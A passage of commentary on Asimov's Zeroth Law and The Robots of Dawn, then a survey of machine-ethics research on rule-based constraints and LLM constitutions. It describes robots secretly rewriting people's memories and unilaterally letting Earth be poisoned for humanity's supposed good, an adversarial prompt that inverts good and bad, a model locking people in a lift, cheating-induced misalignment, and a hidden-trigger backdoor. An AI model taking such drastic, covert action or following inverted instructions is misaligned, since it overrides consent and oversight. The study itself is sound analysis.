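Vasilia, who has worked out that Giskard is telepathic and wants him back, attacks the new law as soon as she hears it. She objects that humanity is only an abstraction. A robot can see whether it has injured a particular person, but nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. Giskard ends the danger she poses by making her forget what she has discovered. This is a more drastic step than he took with Baley, whom he allowed to keep his knowledge.

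Daneel later answers that humanity is something a robot can point to after all, because Giskard can sense the "hum" of mental activity from the whole population of Earth, and one can imagine a similar hum from the whole Galaxy. Clarke suspects that robots who learn to reason about abstractions will also learn sophistry. The hum shows that many people are alive and thinking, but not what would be good for them in a thousand years, and only Giskard can hear it.

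Giskard raises his own objection, telling Daneel that the First Law deals with particular individuals and certainties, while the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke replies that Asimov is exaggerating the contrast, because protecting one person also involves probabilities. Robbie, for example, could not be certain that the tractor would hit the little girl. But Clarke agrees that probabilities are far harder to estimate for large groups.

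To apply the Zeroth Law well, the robots would need what the novel calls the Laws of Humanics, general rules of human behaviour that would let them predict what a population will do. The robots admit that these laws "may not even exist". The idea becomes psychohistory only later. Until then, a robot cannot properly work out what the Zeroth Law requires of it.

The robots accept the duty anyway because they think they can carry it out better than anyone else. They eventually decide that choosing between groups of people is not enough and that they "must be able to shape" them. Clarke remarks that people in this book seem more like the robots' playthings. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 thesis on the robot novels, Chatterjee reads them much more hopefully, as a movement towards equality and mutual respect between humans and robots. The friendship between Baley and Daneel supports that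 reading, but Giskard's treatment of Baley and Vasilia does not, because he alters their minds without their consent.

### The poisoning of Earth

Amadiro still resents his defeat by Baley. With an ambitious younger roboticist, Levular Mandamus, he plans to make Earth uninhabitable, using a device that speeds up the natural radioactive decay in its crust. Giskard is partly responsible for Amadiro's grievance, because he destroyed Jander and so brought Baley to Aurora. He does not seem to have allowed for this consequence.

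The robots find the two men at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the site of a real nuclear accident in 1979. Giskard alters Amadiro's brain to stop him, and the strain nearly overwhelms his own. Mandamus then says he never shared Amadiro's wish to poison Earth within a few years and would instead spread the process over many decades, giving people time to leave. He argues that the disaster would push them out to new planets and break the Settlers' almost religious attachment to Earth, which keeps them from going further. Gizmodo calls these reasons lies that Mandamus tells to defend himself, while Stoskopf reports them as his real views.

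Giskard accepts the argument, lets the slow version of the plan go ahead, and erases Mandamus's memory of it. People will suffer and die over the following centuries as Earth decays, and he does not consult any of them. He also cannot be certain that humanity will benefit, and his mind begins to shut down.

Competing potentials help to explain why. The First Law is part of his brain's structure, whereas he has only reasoned his way to the Zeroth. To use invented figures again, suppose the First Law pushes against the decision with a strength of 10, and the Zeroth Law would pull towards it with a strength of 16 if he were certain of the benefit. At three-quarters certainty the pull is 12, and he can act. If his confidence then falls to five-eighths, the pull drops to 10, which equals the push and leaves him deadlocked. Baley could free R. Geronimo from a similar deadlock by withdrawing an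 order, but Giskard's doesn't come from an order, so it can't be ended that way.

On this account, the reasoning that Giskard survived in the Jander case destroys him on Earth because the stakes there are much higher. Nobody died as a result of Jander's destruction, and most of the harm to people could be repaired. Before Giskard stops functioning, he tells Daneel how to rewire himself so that he too can read and adjust minds.

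Asimov also had a practical reason for this ending. His novel *Pebble in the Sky* (1950) had shown a radioactive Earth in the distant future and implied that a nuclear war had caused it. Critics had pointed out that a war leaving so much radiation would have killed everyone, so Asimov needed another cause, and Giskard's decision supplied one. David Langford, reviewing the sequel in 1987, thought the Zeroth Law amounted to saying that the end justifies the means, and he thought Asimov did not seem worried by this. Giskard's death suggests that Asimov had some worry, although the book also treats Giskard's decision as correct.

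In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), travellers find Daneel on the Moon, where he has been secretly guiding human history for thousands of years. He helped create both psychohistory and Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share one mind. He admits that he and the other robots could never decide in practice what injures humanity, because humanity is an abstraction, as Vasilia had objected. The book ends with a choice to join all human minds into one. Inaba finds this choice disturbing and doubts that Asimov himself favoured it, though it would at last give Daneel a humanity he could identify.

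### How much of the Zeroth Law is in the 1983 novel

The reasoning behind the Zeroth Law already appears in *The Robots of Dawn*. Giskard does definite harm to a few people for a distant benefit to many, decides alone and hides what he has done. The discussions of psychohistory suggest the kind of knowledge he would need to do this well. But nobody in the novel states a law about humanity or ranks one above the First Law, and when the Zeroth Law does appear, Daneel, not Giskard, states it.

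The basic idea was not new in 1983. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" had already put humanity first in 1950, and a few people lost their positions as a result. In *The Robots of Dawn*, Giskard destroys a robot and damages the lives of those around it, and in *Robots and Empire* (1985) he lets the inhabitants of a whole planet suffer. The harm is greater each time, and Asimov wrote a separate law to justify it only in the last case. He may not have planned that law in 1983, since he later recalled deciding to write *Robots and Empire* after the success of *The Robots of Dawn*.

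Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation of *The Caves of Steel* had already come close to the wording of the Zeroth Law. It changed Baley's cynical version of the First Law so that the harm had to benefit humanity in general, not the person hurt.

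## Rule-based machine ethics after Asimov, 1993 to 2026

Asimov died in April 1992. In December 1993 and January 1994, the magazine *IEEE Computer* published Clarke's two-part article on the Three Laws. The article treats the stories as an engineering thought experiment about whether the laws would control a machine if a designer built them into it. Both parts draw evidence from *The Robots of Dawn*, including its account of freeze-out and Giskard's manipulation of people.

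### Clarke's case against rules

A robot given rules in ordinary language has to work out what the words mean. In Asimov's "Risk" (1955), a robot has orders to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly". It obeys, but because robots are much stronger than people, it bends the bar and ruins an experiment. Clarke wonders how a robot would apply the word "human" to people with more and more artificial parts, and whether it could still tell humans from machines once machines could pass for human in conversation.

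A useful robot also needs judgment, because almost anything it does carries some risk to somebody. It has to decide whose orders to obey, and one story raises the question of whether it should obey a child, a criminal or a decent person who doesn't understand the consequences. Clarke imagines a man who orders a robot to hurt someone and threatens to kill himself if it refuses, so a human may come to harm whether or not it obeys.

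Deadlock can be less obvious than a freeze-out. A robot may keep collecting information about a danger until it is too late to help, or it may take an order to wait too literally. If a robot stops monitoring its surroundings while it waits, an intruder could disable a robot guard just by telling it to do nothing until it hears its name.

Clarke's last worry is paternalism. In "Reason" (1941), a robot keeps the engineers out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can, and the First Law supports its decision. The Zeroth Law extends this paternalism to humanity as a whole. Asimov's robots could take power without the force that earlier writers had imagined robots using.

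Clarke then tries to write down all the rules that the robots in the stories seem to follow, and finds that he needs several more. Under these added rules, a robot may not act unless the laws govern it, and may not help build a robot that they do not govern. It must also do the job it was designed for and obey any robot placed in charge of it. Each addition brings new words to interpret and new conflicts to settle. He concludes that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules.

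Fiction can support part of this verdict, because one possible case is enough to show that a rule can fail, even if a novelist made it up. The Solarian overseer that counts only people with the right accent as human is a good example, since a real designer could make a similar mistake. Giskard is a weaker example because his case depends on mind reading.

But reliability depends on how often rules fail, and the stories cannot show that. Asimov needed trouble for his plots, so readers hear little about the robots that work for years without incident. The stories also cover only one family of laws. Clarke's attempt to complete the list is better evidence for his general claim, because it shows how quickly a simple code grows complicated, but it does not prove that every code must fail. Earlier in the article he is more careful and calls some of the weaknesses "probably inherent in any set of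 laws".

His practical advice holds even if the verdict is too strong. He wants designers to use the laws as guidelines, auditors to check that safety controls work, and legislators to settle in advance who is liable for harm. He also wants people to keep making the decisions that nobody can reduce to a clear procedure.

### Hybrids, designers and a dithering robot

Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act in morally acceptable ways, looked for alternatives to a fixed code. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen proposed combining rules with learning. Rules are clear but cannot cover every situation. Learning from experience makes a machine more flexible, though it may learn the wrong behavior.

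In the same year, Robin Murphy and David Woods shifted the responsibility to the people who design and deploy robots. Their replacement for the First Law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Under this rule, Fastolfe would arguably bear much of the blame for Jander's destruction, since a child reprogrammed Giskard in his house.

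Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested a minimal version of the First Law on real robots in 2014. Their rescuer robot predicted the results of its possible moves and tried to intercept other robots, which stood in for humans, before they reached a danger. When two of these "humans" were in danger at once, the rescuer often dithered because it kept recalculating as it moved, so it could abandon one rescue for the other and complete neither. The advanced robots in *The Robots of Dawn* avoid this by choosing at random and then sticking to the choice.

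### Testing Asimov's laws on language models

In 2009 roboticists were still objecting that they could not program Asimov's laws because "they are in English". Large language models removed this obstacle, since a developer can give the model the rules as text. A written set of principles for training or instructing an AI model is called a constitution.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used science fiction to test such constitutions. They prompted a language model to list works in which a robot or an AI makes an important decision, which yielded 824 titles, including 95 non-fiction books. For each work, the model described the decisive moments, what the machine did, and better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

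The model wrote all this without consulting the works, and it made mistakes. In its version of *The Terminator*, the computer Skynet launches nuclear missiles to preserve the planet, whereas in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself. The list of works, where *The Robots of Dawn* is number 686, also contains errors. It includes Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, a fantasy novel with no robots, and it has Daniel Wilson's *Robopocalypse* twice under different spellings. Sermanet and colleagues argue that such errors hardly matter, because an invented dilemma can be as difficult as one from an actual work.

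Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions. These questions come from only six works, of which one, "Runaround", is by Asimov, so the labelled set does not cover Giskard's choices. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed, which are probably the easier ones. Random guessing would match human judgment about 52% of the time. The decisions that machines made in the fiction matched it 21.2% of the time, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with the best constitution.

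The three figures are not strictly comparable. The fictional machines are scored on what they did, in stories whose plots depended on something going wrong, while Gemini only had to judge a list of possible actions. It was asked whether each action was desirable when it had no constitution, and whether the action broke the rules when it had one. The second question is usually easier, so some of the rise from 79.4% to 95.8% may come from the change of question.

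As a constitution, the Three Laws scored 95.8% after Gemini had amended them once. Asimov's own wording scored 91.0%, as did the Four Laws, which include the Zeroth, and the single instruction to do what is best for humanity. The amended laws led to 181 correct answers out of 189, nine more than the 172 with Asimov's wording.

A companion paper, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), introduced the ASIMOV Benchmark, which mostly covers everyday dangers. It uses hospital injury reports, ethical dilemmas, and pictures of homes and offices to which an image generator has added hazards. In both papers the researchers also ran a hostile test, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey any constitution it had. The table shows what percentage of the time Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people.

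| Rules given to the model | SciFi-Benchmark, normal | SciFi-Benchmark, hostile | ASIMOV Benchmark, normal | ASIMOV Benchmark, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 23.3 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Three Laws | 91.0 | 70.9 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Three Laws, amended once | 95.8 | 45.0 | 83.0 | 56.5 |
| 128 rules drawn from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5 | 92.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 |

The Three Laws raise the model's score on everyday dangers by only 1.5 points. They help far more in the hostile test, where the model can no longer rely on its own judgment of good and bad, though part of the gain here too comes from the easier question. The single amendment helps in one normal test but makes the laws much less effective in both hostile tests.

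Long lists of specific rules hold up best. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can check without any idea of what is good. But these lists can get long. The 128 amended rules run to about 309,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Specific rules can also produce silly results. In a live trial, a model given a list of rules flagged someone cutting a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item.

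General rules have the opposite weakness. A robot that took the First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because it would have to injure the patient. An automatic amendment changes the prohibition into a duty to minimise harm, which allows the surgery but leaves more to the robot's judgement.

### One rule, several readings

On the injury reports, the Three Laws raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0% but lowered Gemini's from 89.7% to 87.6%. These changes are small, but they raise the question of whether the two models interpret the laws in the same way.

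*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which the researchers put GPT-4 in charge of a lift under the Three Laws. They told it that, according to an earlier passenger, a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. A couple who seemed not to know this then got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety, which is the paternalism Clarke had warned about, and it did so based on a stranger's report. When the researchers later said that some time had passed, GPT-4 let the couple out because further confinement might do more harm than good. Both decisions are defensible readings of the same laws.

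For a larger test, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2023. Five other models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, the five disagreed in more than half of the conversations. On the rule that replies should show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, they disagreed in more than 85%.

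These figures make the disagreement look greater than it is, because a single dissenting model breaks agreement. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, all five would agree in about 0.87⁵, or 50%, of cases. But each would have to depart from it nearly a third of the time to produce the lower agreement rate on humanity's benefit. That gives some support to Vasilia's complaint that nobody can point to humanity.

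To reduce disagreement over what rules mean, He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from lawyers. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or by its purpose, generally reduced disagreement. Rewriting the rules worked better. The researchers had one model apply five rules under twelve methods of interpretation and measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split). Disagreement over a rule about minimising threats to humanity fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after a small change of wording.

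The new rules may be easier to agree on because they require less. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. Most of the seven people who checked the new wording saw no substantial change of meaning, yet a reply that never mentions torture satisfies the new version and arguably breaks the original. Three of the five rewritten rules turn a duty into a prohibition in this way. The robots in "Little Lost Robot" had a First Law shortened along the same lines.

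Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating at programming tasks, can make it behave unethically on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) tried to prevent this by having a small model check its own answers against the Three Laws during such training. Answers that failed became examples of what to avoid. Over five runs, the model's average score for ethical behaviour was 91, against 85 without any protection, and it learned the programming task just as well.

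Kolář then replaced the Three Laws in turn with the Four Laws, the question of what Jesus would do, and the legal standard of a reasonable person, but the differences were negligible. Most likely the model had already learned roughly what ethical behaviour is, and any of these prompts was enough to make it apply what it had learned. But the test consisted of 24 harmless questions, which would rarely set one person's safety against humanity's, so it cannot show whether a model with the Zeroth Law would make Giskard's choice. The self-check also failed to detect a model trained to misbehave only on a hidden signal until that signal appeared.

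### Written rules and judgment in 2026

The strongest argument for written rules is that people can read, test and improve them. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no perfect constitution exists, but they value rules that a hospital or a factory can edit for its own needs. A model can also cite the rule behind a refusal, so someone can check whether it applied the rule sensibly. Clarke had feared that the values in old robots would be scattered through their programming and hard to change. A written constitution partly addresses this concern, since its owner can at least replace the text.

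In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object that companies mostly write these documents themselves, with too little public scrutiny. They propose that AI systems follow laws made by legitimate public institutions and use legal methods to interpret those laws when the text doesn't settle a question. They offer this as a minimum standard, to which developers would add other safeguards. It would at least make it harder for a manufacturer to decide privately who counts as human, as the Solarians did.

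Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies mainly on Claude's judgment. Anthropic explains what behaviour it wants and why, and adds a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons. These prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions but do not require it to stop others from doing the same things, so they have no equivalent of the First Law's clause about inaction.

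Anthropic also asks Claude not to take drastic action on its own, even for what looks like the greater good, and to raise objections or decline to help instead. One reason is that Claude may have too little information or may be being deceived. This guidance would arguably rule out Giskard's secret destruction of Jander even if he had judged the consequences correctly.

The idea of hardcoding Asimov's laws into AI still has supporters. In September 2026 Tyler Winklevoss, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini, called for developers to do this, and Gizmodo published a reply. Developers can already give a model the laws, but they cannot make it incapable of breaking them, as Asimov's positronic brains are. In the hostile test on everyday dangers, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was given the Three Laws and still misjudged more than a third of the cases.

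An article in *Nautilus* that month named *The Robots of Dawn* among the novels that suggest robots may do the most harm when they obey most closely. This is true of Giskard if obeying means following the First Law as he understands it, since nobody ordered him to destroy Jander.
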